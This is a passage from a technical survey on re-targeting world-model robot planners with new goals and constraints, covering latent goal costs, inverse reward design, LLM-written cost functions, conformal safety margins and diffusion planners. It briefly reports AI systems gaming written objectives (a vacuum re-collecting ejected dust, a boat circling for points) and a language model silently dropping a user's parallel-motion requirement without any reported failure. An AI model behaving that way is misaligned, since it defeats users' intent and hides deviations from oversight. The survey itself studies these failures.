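Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this in simulation with *DINO-WM*. They froze DINOv2, an image encoder trained on large image collections, and trained only a predictor on logs from each environment. They then planned with CEM towards 50 randomly chosen goals per task. The planner reached 98% of the goals in a maze, 96% in two rooms joined by a door, 92% with a robot arm and 90% when pushing a block into a given position. They also trained DreamerV3 on the same logs without rewards and used it for planning. It reached every goal in the first two tasks but only 64% and 30% in the last two.

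Much of the result depends on spatial detail. DINO-WM keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image. When Zhou and colleagues replaced these with one DINOv2 vector per image, success at block pushing fell from 90% to 44%. The model also depended on its training data, succeeding in 34% of trials with object shapes absent from that data. The pushing goals were at most 25 steps away.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied the method to physical robots. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and trained a predictor called V-JEPA 2-AC on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video without rewards or task labels. They tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a policy that also accepts a goal image.

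| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The planner looked less far ahead than the last two rows suggest, because people had divided those tasks into parts and it handled one part at a time. Assran and colleagues supplied three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished placement. The planner worked toward the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. In a timed comparison, it planned only one action ahead, with each action limited to about 13 cm, and took 16 seconds to choose it. A planner built on Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes.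 The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand, because the model has to infer from the image alone which way a command will move the arm.

A goal picture has to exist before anyone has done the task. It also specifies too much, because the latent distance counts every image patch. A user who wants the cup on the shelf and does not care where the arm ends up cannot express this with one picture and a plain latent distance. A single picture also cannot show a speed limit or a preferred route.

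### States that look close but are far away

Latent distance measures how similar the encoder's representations of two images are, but the planner needs a measure of how far the system still has to go to reach the goal. The two measures often agree near the goal but can differ widely farther from it.

*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, by Mylonas and Spyropoulos, shows that latent distance from a goal image can be a misleading cost. The test used a ball in one of two rooms joined by a doorway. To exclude prediction errors, they rendered an image of the ball at every permitted position and computed its latent distance from the goal image. Some positions on the wrong side of the wall scored well because they looked like the goal, even though the ball would have had to go through the doorway to reach it. With this cost, the planner succeeded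 in 21 of 25 trials that started in the goal's room and in 6 of 25 that started in the other.

A small example shows why a perfect model does not help. Suppose the cart runs on a U-shaped track through the points (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (2,1), (2,2), (1,2) and (0,2). It starts at the first point, can move one point per step, and has the last point as its goal. The squared straight-line distances to the goal are 4, 5, 8, 5, 4, 1 and 0. A planner that looks three steps ahead and scores only the final position can stay put at a cost of 4 or drive to (2,1) at a cost of 5, so it never moves. It needs a horizon of five steps to find a final position that beats the starting point. If someone sets (2,1) as the goal first and the last point afterwards, a horizon of three is enough for each half of the journey.

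One remedy is to learn a better cost. Mylonas and Spyropoulos left the encoder and world model frozen and added a small network, *A*, which transforms the latent vectors only when the planner compares them:

$$c(\hat z, z_g) = \lVert A(\hat z) - A(z_g) \rVert^2 .$$

At first *A* changes nothing, so the planner uses the ordinary distance. It practises from starting points near the goal, where that distance is reliable. In a successful run, later images should usually be closer to the goal than earlier ones, so training penalises *A* whenever a later image does not score better than an earlier one by a margin *m*:

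$$L = \max\{0,\; m + c(\text{later}) - c(\text{earlier})\}.$$

The planner then starts from further away with the improved cost, and the cycle repeats until the starting points cover the whole space. On goals not used in this training, success in the two rooms rose from 54% to 98%. Where the wall blocked the straight path, it rose from 4 to 22 of 23 trials. In a U-shaped maze, success rose from 82% to 96%.

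After this training, a new goal in the same environment needs only a new picture. The training required 6,121 practice runs in the two rooms and a signal marking each success. Those runs are easy to collect for a simulated ball with two coordinates, but the number of starting points needed grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. When the researchers moved the wall and the door, the learned cost still ranked 86% of pairs of positions in the right order, against 72% for the original cost, but they did not test whether the planner succeeded in the new layout.

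Another remedy is to keep the same cost function and search more widely. Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026) did this in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* by growing a tree of predicted states that spreads into unexplored regions, then refining the best branch with a short run of CEM. They tested it on a real arm pushing a 5 cm cube, where the hardest problems required the arm to go round the cube before pushing it back. In one of these, the cost stayed flat for about 60% of the path. CEM and MPPI each solved 5 of 10 such problems, and the better of two tree searches solved 9. Gao and colleagues still consider the goal metric the weakest part of their system.

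### Goals beyond the horizon

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how far away a goal can be before it stops giving the planner a usable signal. They used Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Starting from a moment in an expert demonstration, they compared the expert's next actions with 100 random alternatives. The world model predicted five steps of each sequence, and the sequence's score was the smallest latent distance between any predicted state and a target image from later in the demonstration. They counted the signal as usable if at most 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

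With five predicted steps, the signal was usable for targets up to five to ten steps ahead, depending on the encoder. The tasks took the expert between 16 and 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend the range. Training it on longer sequences helped only up to about five steps.

The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and scored plans by the true distances of the hand and the objects from the target. With five-step plans, the planner succeeded in 92% of trials when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. The success rate with the learned model was 40% at twenty steps, so its prediction errors can explain very little of the failure. When the planner predicted all the way to the target, the scores were usable again at twenty steps, the furthest distance in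 that test.

Alrasheed and colleagues also let the planner control the simulated robot on sixteen complete tasks.

| Target | Steps predicted | New observations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the finished task | 5 | No | 23% |
| Image of the finished task | 5 | Yes | 30% |
| Image of the finished task | 30, same computation | Yes | 47% |
| Image of the finished task | 30, six times the computation | Yes | 52% |
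| Subgoals five steps ahead | 5 | Yes | 76% |

Replanning from fresh observations corrects the planner's estimate of where it is, but does little when the planner has no signal for which direction leads to the goal. Subgoals helped far more, but they came from an expert's demonstration of the same episode, which someone setting a new goal would not have.

Swapping the goal image is enough to change the objective only when the goal is near. For a distant goal, the user must also find intermediate images, run a longer search, or use a cost function that measures progress. A terminal value learned for an earlier objective won't work for the new one, so some researchers use a value that takes the goal as an input. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes work by Destrade and colleagues that shapes the latent space so that distances approximate such a value.

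A trained policy can also narrow the search. Alrasheed and colleagues let a policy that follows verbal instructions propose eight action sequences and used the world model to choose among them, again with nearby subgoals from demonstrations. Success rose from 65% to 77% on the sixteen main tasks and from 25% to 49% on close variants of trained tasks. On tasks with new objects or movements it stayed near zero, because none of the policy's proposals was good. This combination helps least with unfamiliar objectives, where re-targeting would be most useful.

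### Costs that leave something out

The problems so far involve a planner that fails to do what the user asked. A planner can also do what was asked and still produce a result the user did not want, because it optimises the cost as written and treats an accidental omission the same as a deliberate one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites the examples of a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust in order to collect it again and a boat in a racing game that circles for points instead of finishing the race.

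Training gives designers many chances to catch such mistakes. They watch what a reward produces, change it and train again, often for weeks, before the policy leaves the laboratory. A cost that an operator types in during a shift has had none of this, and its first test may be on the machine itself. On the other hand, correction is quick. Yu and colleagues taught a simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk with four successive instructions, each prompted by watching the result of the last. This is a good way to work in a simulator, but near people the first attempt already matters. For that reason, limits that the machine must never trade away belong in constraints, not in the cost. (A plan can also score well because the world model is wrong, which no rewording of the cost will cure.)

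### Treating the written cost as evidence

Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted, not as a definition of it. This evidence is good only for the environments the designer had in mind.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each trajectory by a vector of features φ, such as the number of steps on grass, and assume that rewards are weighted sums of these features. The designer writes weights *w̃* while thinking of a training environment. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that *w̃* produces there. If the true weights are *w*, the model assumes that the designer's probability of writing *w̃* is

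$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi).$$

In words, people tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they are thinking about. A large β represents a careful designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where *P*(*w*) is the probability before anyone reads the written reward, and *Z*(*w*) adds up the numerator over all the rewards the designer could have written.

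In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. No behaviour in her training environment touches lava, so the lava feature is zero whatever reward she writes. The true weight on lava therefore drops out of both the numerator and *Z*. If the weights were independent in the prior, reading her reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the true weight on lava, even if her formula gives lava a weight of zero.

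Uncertainty alone does not make the planner cautious. Suppose every step costs 1, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. A short route takes four steps, one of them on lava, while a detour over dirt takes eight. On average the lava weight is zero, so the short route scores −4 and the detour −8, and a planner that maximises the average drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case. They draw a set of plausible weights and choose the trajectory ξ that maximises

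$$\sum_{s\in\xi}\;\min_{w}\; w\cdot\phi(s).$$

Now the short route scores −14 and the planner takes the detour. Rewards have no natural zero, so this method also needs a reference point. The researchers got the best results when they measured each feature relative to its average in the training environment.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on simulated grid maps with no lava in training and about 5% lava in the test. Inverse reward design entered lava less often than a planner that took the reward literally, even when the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw sensor values whose pattern depended on the terrain. Both planners did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target. The literal planner did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to infer the true weights from behaviour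 planned on the classifier's terrain labels, which are not a weighted sum of the sensor values.

A cautious planner also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, so it would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The method has to solve planning problems while it infers the weights, which was slow even on small maps. It also fails if no weighted sum of the features comes close to the true objective. The experiments used simulated designers, whose errors were much simpler than those of real people. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the restriction to weighted sums and requires only a prior over true rewards and a workable approximation of the resulting probabilities. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously with those probabilities, including the worst case over a whole trajectory.

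For re-targeting, the most useful part of this work may be the information it requires. The operator would have to record the surroundings each new cost was meant for, so that the planner can detect when it has left them. A cost written in a hurry would also need a lower β, which spreads the probability over more alternatives and makes the worst case worse.

### Instructions in ordinary language

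Most people who want a robot to do something different cannot write a cost function. Yu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to write it for them. One call to the model described the desired motion in a fixed template. A second call turned that description into weights and targets for ready-made cost terms, and a planner then chose the robot's actions using a physics simulator as its model. The system handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks reliably, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model combined ready-made skills. Without the first call, the language model often left out necessary terms. For example, when asked to open a drawer, it included a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle.

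Later systems differ in how much they let the language model write. *CoRAL* (2026) has it write the whole cost function for an MPPI planner. The model is instructed to include terms for distance to the goal, contact, effort and time where they apply, and to work out subgoals for tasks with several phases. *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026) lets the model suggest only new cost weights and constraint bounds for an existing controller, which continues to enforce its own feasibility constraints. Restricting the model to weights and bounds prevents many mistakes, but it also limits which objectives the model can specify.

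Code that runs can still express the wrong task. *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a trial as a success only if the code runs and the resulting trajectory does what the instruction required. *M³P-R1* (2026), which trains a language model to write motion-planning programs, breaks down the failures. In 42% the program did not run, and in 30% it divided up the space too coarsely for the solver. In only 10% did the program run and produce a plan but get the meaning wrong, for example by flying round the wrong side of an obstacle. These last failures are the most worrying because they produce no error message.

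In *Natural-Language to Nav2*, Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors get through. Their system turns an operator's sentence into a structured policy with destinations, forbidden zones, zone costs and time limits. A validator checks the policy, and a conventional navigation planner then uses it without modification. They used 150 commands to test a keyword parser and four small language models that run on a local workstation.

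| Translator | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Rejected | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword parser | 44 | 101 | 5 | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 107 | 20 | 23 | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 10 | 18 | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 141 | 7 | 2 | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 142 | 3 | 5 | 2.1% |

In six of the language models' 40 wrong acceptances, the policy left out part of the command, either a forbidden zone or a rule about keeping away from people. The system's checks caught all 37 faults that the researchers planted, such as malformed output, impossible values and conflicting rules, but a policy with a missing rule can still be consistent. Larger models would probably make fewer errors, but the researchers wrote the commands themselves, and real operators may be less clear.

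A requirement can also be lost after it has been translated correctly. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a language model first correctly planned for two trucks to move in parallel, as the user had asked. When the control software reported a possible collision, the model sometimes repaired the plan by sending one truck after the other. The new plan was safe and executable, so the software reported no failure, even though the trucks would no longer move in parallel.

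Some systems translate instructions into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen eventually, always or in a certain order. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) defines a translator's accuracy as the probability that its formula is equivalent to the one the user intended, and aims to translate accurately without asking the user anything. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) can ask the user for help. It uses conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out examples to keep the error rate below a chosen level, provided that new instructions resemble those examples. With targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, it translated 94.44%, 96.77% and 99.24% of instructions correctly and asked for help in 0%, 2.5% and 4% of cases. The two results just below target are within the variation expected from tests of this size.

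Most of the remaining errors were misplaced parentheses. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", one formula required the robot to take the picture at some point and to be at monument 3 at every moment, so a robot that started anywhere else would break the rule immediately. An operator who cannot read the notation would be unlikely to notice the error. A structured policy like the one Chae and colleagues use is easier to check, because the operator can compare the listed zones and destinations with the original request before the robot sets off.

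## Adding a constraint to the planner

After an operator has described a forbidden zone correctly, the description still has to change which plan the controller picks. Engineers can add a penalty to the cost of plans that enter the zone, discard such plans during the search, or give the limit to an optimiser as a condition that every solution must meet. (With a diffusion planner, they can also reweight the trajectories that it generates.)

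### Penalties and the penalty threshold

A penalty needs no change to the search, but whether it works depends on the rest of the cost. If the cart's goal is at 2 and a new rule forbids positions above 1, an engineer could add a penalty *w* for each step above 1 instead of removing the plans that break the rule. The plan that visits 1, 2 and 2 then costs 1 + 2*w*, and the plan that visits 1, 1 and 1, which follows the rule, costs 3. The best plans with one step above the limit cost 2 + *w*, halfway between those two, so none of them is ever the only plan with the lowest cost. The planner therefore sends the cart past the limit whenever *w* is below 1.

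The engineer sets *w* to 5, tests the cart, and sees it stop at 1 as intended. Later, another user multiplies the goal cost by ten. The plan that violates the limit now costs 10 + 2*w* = 20 and the plan that stays within it costs 30, so the cart drives past the limit. Moving the goal can have the same effect. With the original goal cost and the goal at 5, driving past the limit reduces the goal cost by more than the penalty adds, even with *w* still at 5.

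| Objective | Cost of the violating plan | Cost of the obedient plan | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at 2 | 1 + 2*w* | 3 | above 1 |
| Goal at 2, goal cost multiplied by ten | 10 + 2*w* | 30 | above 10 |
| Goal at 5 | 29 + 2*w* | 48 | above 9.5 |

Changing the goal can cancel a limit that someone expressed as a penalty, even if nobody edits the penalty. The software reports no error because the planner is working as designed.

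Optimisation theory gives a general form of this threshold for penalties that grow in proportion to the size of the violation. Such a penalty has the same effect as a hard limit if its weight exceeds the constraint's largest Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much loosening the limit slightly would reduce the cost. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) notes that this value is difficult to compute because the condition has to hold for every state in which the controller may have to plan. The multiplier also scales with the cost, so multiplying the goal cost by ten multiplies the required weight by ten. If the weight is too large, the optimiser can no longer detect differences in the original cost.

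Engineers still use penalties, because a hard limit can leave the planner with no acceptable plan, for instance after a gust has pushed a drone past the limit. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) describes softened constraints as a common precaution against this.

### Discarding plans and constraining the optimiser

Discarding a plan that violates the constraint is equivalent to giving it an infinite penalty, which no other cost can outweigh. In a sampling planner such as CEM or MPPI, this takes one extra test per candidate plan, and the test can be any yes-or-no rule.

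A tight limit may leave few candidates. If each of 12 steps had an independent one-in-five chance of breaking the limit, about 7% of random sequences would stay within it. With a one-in-two chance, a batch of 1,000 would usually contain no acceptable sequence. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) also point out in *JEPA-Shield* that averaging acceptable plans can produce an unacceptable one. Suppose half the acceptable plans take a robot to the left of a pillar and half to the right. Their average runs into the pillar. Both CEM and MPPI compute such averages, so the planner has to check the final plan as well as the samples.

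A gradient-based optimiser adjusts a whole plan at once. It calculates how a small change in each action would affect the cost and the constraint, then changes the actions to lower the cost while keeping the constraint satisfied. This avoids relying on random sampling to find a good plan, but the constraint must be a number that changes smoothly with the actions, such as the distance to the edge of the zone, instead of a yes-or-no answer. The optimiser can also settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but much worse than a different route.

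Whichever method engineers use, they can keep the constraint separate from preferences among plans. In the robot controller described in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), learned estimates of progress and risk only rank the candidate plans. The robot may execute only candidates that pass a separate, fixed check of its geometry and physical limits. A mistake in the learned estimates can make the robot choose a poor plan, but not one that fails the check. The check still depends on an accurate map of the surroundings.

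### Limits that hold only in prediction

When the goal lies beyond a limit, the lowest-cost plan that obeys the limit usually runs right along it. In the plan, the cart stops at exactly 1, so the real cart will break the limit if an error in the world model puts it even slightly further on.

The standard remedy is *constraint tightening*: the planner obeys a stricter limit than the real one, with a margin at least as large as the possible error. If one predicted step can be wrong by at most ε, and the dynamics multiply an existing error by up to *L* at each step, the margin after *j* steps has to be

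$$m_j = \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{j-1}).$$

With ε = 0.1 and *L* = 1, the planner must keep the cart's predicted position below 0.9 after one step, 0.8 after two and 0.7 after three. With *L* = 1.5, the margin reaches 11.3 at the tenth step, and the cart would have to move far to the left to satisfy the constraint. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) warns that such worst-case margins can eliminate every acceptable plan.

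Feedback keeps the margins smaller. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) describes a method in which a correction rule continually pushes the real state back towards the planned one. If the correction halves the existing error at each step, the margin in the cart example never exceeds 0.2, however long the plan.

These calculations require a value for ε, but engineers usually can't prove one for a neural network. They can instead accept a small probability of failure. A *chance constraint* requires that all limits hold throughout the plan with probability at least 1 − α, where α might be 5%. Engineers can't check this exactly because they don't know the probability of every possible error, but they can measure errors on recorded runs.

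### Setting the margin from measured errors

Conformal calibration turns such measurements into a margin. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, set out the usual procedure for a car that must predict where a pedestrian will walk. The same steps work for the cart:

1. Set aside *N* recorded runs that played no part in training.
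2. For each run, compare the predicted and real positions at every step and keep the largest error.
3. Sort these *N* errors and take the *k*-th smallest, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. Use that error as the margin in the constraint.

With 99 runs and α = 10%, *k* is 90. If the next run resembles the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. If that error is 0.3, the planner keeps the cart's predicted position at or below 0.7. The margin covers all steps of the plan together because each run's recorded error is the one from its worst step. This method makes no assumptions about the network or the shape of its errors, but it needs enough runs. With only eight, *k* would be 9, which is more than the number of recorded errors, so no finite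 margin would be enough.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of runs that someone might have recorded. A particular set may contain unusually small errors and give too narrow a margin. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this average guarantee from a stronger one that holds, with high confidence, for the set actually used. The stronger guarantee can require a much wider margin. With 1,000 runs and α = 5%, the ordinary margin is the 951st smallest error. A correction that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use would raise it to the 998th to give 99% confidence.

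### Why a new goal can invalidate the margin

The ranking argument depends on the next run being *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that only chance determines where it ranks among them. Re-targeting can break this assumption because a new objective leads the machine to different states and actions.

In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) used a DINO-WM model and 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm to calibrate an error bound mostly on small movements and test it mostly on large ones. The bound should have covered 90% of errors. Under the strongest shift toward large movements, it covered 55.0%, although neither the model nor the arm had changed.

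Mittal and Gupta restored coverage to 90.9% by weighting each calibration error by the probability of its state and action under the new behaviour, divided by their probability under the old. A small classifier estimated the weights by learning to tell old examples from new ones, which requires no measured outcomes from the new behaviour. The test was favourable because they gave the classifier only the quantity they had used to create the shift. They also resampled existing recordings instead of running a planner with a new goal. The method can't correct for actions missing from the recordings, such as moving left if the cart has never done so, because there are no errors to reweight.

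*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robot policies that follow verbal instructions, reports a similar failure. A threshold designed to flag 10% of replanning decisions flagged 39% on a different set of tasks.

Reweighting doesn't help if other people react to the machine. A pedestrian in front of an accelerating car behaves differently from one in front of a slow car, so the errors change even when the positions are identical. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle this by limiting how fast the plan changes. After each round they recalibrate on new data, then add a margin proportional to the largest difference between the old and new commands. A sudden change of destination could make that difference very large, and therefore the margin too.

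### JEPA-Shield

Margins are easiest to interpret when they apply to physical quantities. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues built JEPA-Shield to recover such quantities from a latent world model and check constraints on them. They trained a version of LeWorldModel on simulated parking, froze it, and then trained two more networks. One converts predicted latent states into the vehicle's future position and heading, and the other marks unsafe areas in the current camera image. For a tractor-trailer, the first network predicts the headings of both the tractor and the trailer, which determine whether the vehicle is about to jackknife.

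Conformal calibration on 1,000 held-out sequences, with α = 5%, puts a margin around each predicted position and angle. The planner checks every constraint against the worst case within these margins. For example, if the trailer's angle is uncertain, the check covers all the ground the trailer might occupy.

When a candidate fails, the system tests whether the vehicle could execute the first action and then stop safely, then the first two actions, and so on. It keeps the longest beginning that passes and adds the stop. Every sample therefore remains usable, whereas discarding failed candidates could leave too few. After averaging the samples, the system applies the same procedure to the result.

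The tests covered 96 parking tasks in each of three simulated settings. The table shows the share of runs in which the vehicle parked correctly with no violation.

| Version | Car | Tractor and trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Same checks, no margins | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| No checks | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Large penalty on predicted lack of clearance | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

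The full system had no violations in 288 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Without the checks, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer runs were unsafe. The penalty version was unsafe in 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of runs in the three settings. It also used a different network to predict clearance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a penalty.

The formal guarantee is narrower than these results. It gives a 95% probability that a plan obeys the constraints if the vehicle executes it to the end without replanning, and it covers only the end of each 0.2-second block of actions. In practice, the vehicle replans after each block. One successful tractor-trailer run lasted 25.4 seconds, or about 127 plans, and a 5% chance of violation for each plan adds up to more than 100%, which gives no useful bound for the whole run. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen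 plan is exchangeable with the calibration sequences, which came from recorded driving and not from this planner. Finally, the calibration covers errors in predicted motion but not in the map of unsafe areas. If the network fails to mark an obstacle, a margin around the vehicle's position can't reliably compensate.

An operator can add any constraint that can be calculated from the predicted position, headings and existing unsafe map, without new labels or training. For example, the operator could add a rectangle that the vehicle must stay out of, a wider gap around obstacles, or a stricter limit on the angle between tractor and trailer. The margins describe errors in motion, so they also apply to the new constraint, as long as the new plans still resemble the calibration data. Avoiding a hazard that the second network never learned to mark, such as wet concrete, would require labelled images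 and more training.

### Pixels to Proofs

Some constraints, such as those on the shape of a rope, are hard to express in positions and angles. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) enforces limits directly in latent space with a gradient-based optimiser. In the three tasks used to test these limits, the latent states are small, with 5 or 12 numbers for the image and the same number for the change since the previous image.

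To add a limit on the state, they label images as acceptable or not and train a small classifier to score each latent vector. They then calibrate the score on held-out unacceptable images, so that the planner treats at most a chosen share of such images as safe. A separate calibration bounds the world model's error at each step. The optimiser, which uses system level synthesis, chooses a plan together with a feedback rule for correcting deviations. It calculates all the latent states that the remaining errors could produce, and requires each one to pass the classifier and stay in the region that the calibration data covers.

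Nath and colleagues tested three limits in simulation, with about 35 starts and goals for each. The table gives the share of runs that obeyed each limit.

| Limit | No constraint | Constraint without margins | Constraint with margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an arm's joint out of a range of angles | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the gripper below 9 cm while moving a cube | 0% | 25.0–30.6% | 94.3% |
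| Move a rope over a bump without touching it | 54.3% | 69.4–77.8% | 100% |

The cube test is a clear case of re-targeting. Without the new constraint, the planner lifted the cube too high in every run, and adding the constraint changed this while the world model stayed fixed. In the rope test, the margins made the planner more cautious, and it reached its goal in 88.6% of runs, compared with 91.7% without them. The margins added little computation, but each decision took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, which is too slow for many machines.

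The system's main theorem states that the real latent state stays within the calculated sets for the length of one plan, with probability at least 1 − δ. Nath and colleagues divide δ, the allowed failure probability, equally among the steps. The theorem assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors, and that the dynamics are close to linear around the plan. They justify the exchangeability assumption by calibrating on the same kind of expert runs used for training, which is less convincing when a new goal or limit takes the robot away from what the experts did. They set the calibration's failure level at 10% for the arm and cube but 40% for the rope, so the perfect record on the rope is much better than its guarantee.

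Staying within the calculated sets keeps the robot safe only if the classifier is right about them. The classifier's calibration applies to randomly drawn unacceptable images, but a planner searches for low-cost plans and may find states that the classifier wrongly accepts.

An operator can change limits on the commands, such as the maximum joint movement per step, without new labels because these limits are numbers in the optimiser. Every new kind of limit on the state needs labelled images, a new classifier and a new calibration, but the world model needs no retraining. The classifier can be tiny (the one for the cube is a weighted sum of 12 numbers). The simulator supplied the labels in these experiments, but on a physical robot someone would have to collect images of the forbidden situation.

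Both systems' guarantees cover only the planning horizon. A car can obey every limit within that horizon and still be going too fast to stop in time afterwards. Safety filters address this problem.

### Constraints the latent state does not represent

Neither a formula nor a classifier can enforce a limit on something the latent state leaves out. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, showed this with a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The robot had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with a world model trained on ordinary camera images, but lifted it every time when a thermal camera was added.

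Ordinary accuracy figures can hide such a gap. A simple classifier on the camera model's latent state correctly labelled 87% of images as safe or unsafe, but most of the images were safe. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy therefore also estimated how much the latent state reduces uncertainty about safety. The reduction was 22% for the ordinary camera and 80% for the thermal one. With some labelled examples, an engineer could run this test before accepting a new constraint.

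The researchers then trained a world model to predict both ordinary and thermal images from ordinary images alone. The robot now lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary because it still could not measure the temperature. This solution requires retraining the world model, so it cannot be used to add a temperature limit immediately.

In another experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera model could recognise a spill but not predict one reliably. It gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. After conformal calibration, the camera-only robot spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle, close to the target of 12%. It achieved this by refusing to pour most of the time, including in 82% of trials with an empty bottle, because calibration added no information about whether the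 bottle was full. With a touch sensor, the robot refused in only 40% of the empty-bottle trials and spilled no more often.

### Rules stated in words

Many safety rules, such as keeping liquids away from electronics or putting the scissors aside before reaching across the table, concern what a robot should do rather than where it may move. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, store such rules as sentences. For each task, one model selects the rules that apply to the scene, and a multimodal language model writes a plan from ready-made steps such as "grasp" and "put". Another model checks the plan and sends it back if it looks unsafe. After three failures, the robot asks a person for help.

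Adding a rule takes one sentence, but the system often fails to apply it. On 150 unseen combinations of task and scene, with 93 rules to choose from, the selector found 37.5% of the rules that applied. Only 40.2% of its selections were correct, and it chose exactly the right set in 2.7% of cases. The inspector did much better: it correctly passed or failed between 90.0% and 97.7% of plans, depending on the model. In a separate trial on 50 scenes, the system learned from the inspector's corrections as it went. People judged the final plan both safe and complete in three of the first ten scenes and five of the last ten.

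Wu and colleagues state that their system does not replace collision avoidance or other low-level safety control. A robot can correctly put the scissors aside first and still swing them past someone's hand, because the rules govern the order of the steps, not the path of the arm.

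## Giving new goals and constraints to a diffusion planner

The planners described so far search over actions with a world model. A *diffusion planner* instead generates all the states and actions of a trajectory at once, and the trajectory resembles those in its training data. It has no separate search whose cost function someone could replace, so a new goal or constraint has to change how the planner generates trajectories or which ones it keeps.

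### Generating a plan by removing noise

A diffusion planner represents a trajectory τ as a table of numbers, with one column for the state and action at each time step. During training, a program mixes a recorded trajectory with random noise ε,

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\;\tau + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\varepsilon,$$

and a network learns to estimate ε from τᵢ. The number ᾱᵢ falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest, where hardly anything of the recorded trajectory remains. Generating a plan reverses this process:

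1. Fill the table with random numbers.
2. Overwrite the first state with the machine's current state.
3. Use the network's noise estimate to compute a slightly cleaner table, μ.
4. Add a little fresh noise to μ, with variance σ².
5. Repeat from step 2, with less noise each time, until none is left.

Different random numbers lead to different plans. If half the recorded trajectories pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, roughly half the generated plans should pass it on each side. The machine usually executes only the first action or two before generating a new plan, as in MPC.

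In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced this design, in a system called Diffuser, to avoid model exploitation. When they used Diffuser only as a world model inside MPPI, it did no better than random, so its strength came from generating plans rather than from more accurate predictions.

### Steering with gradients

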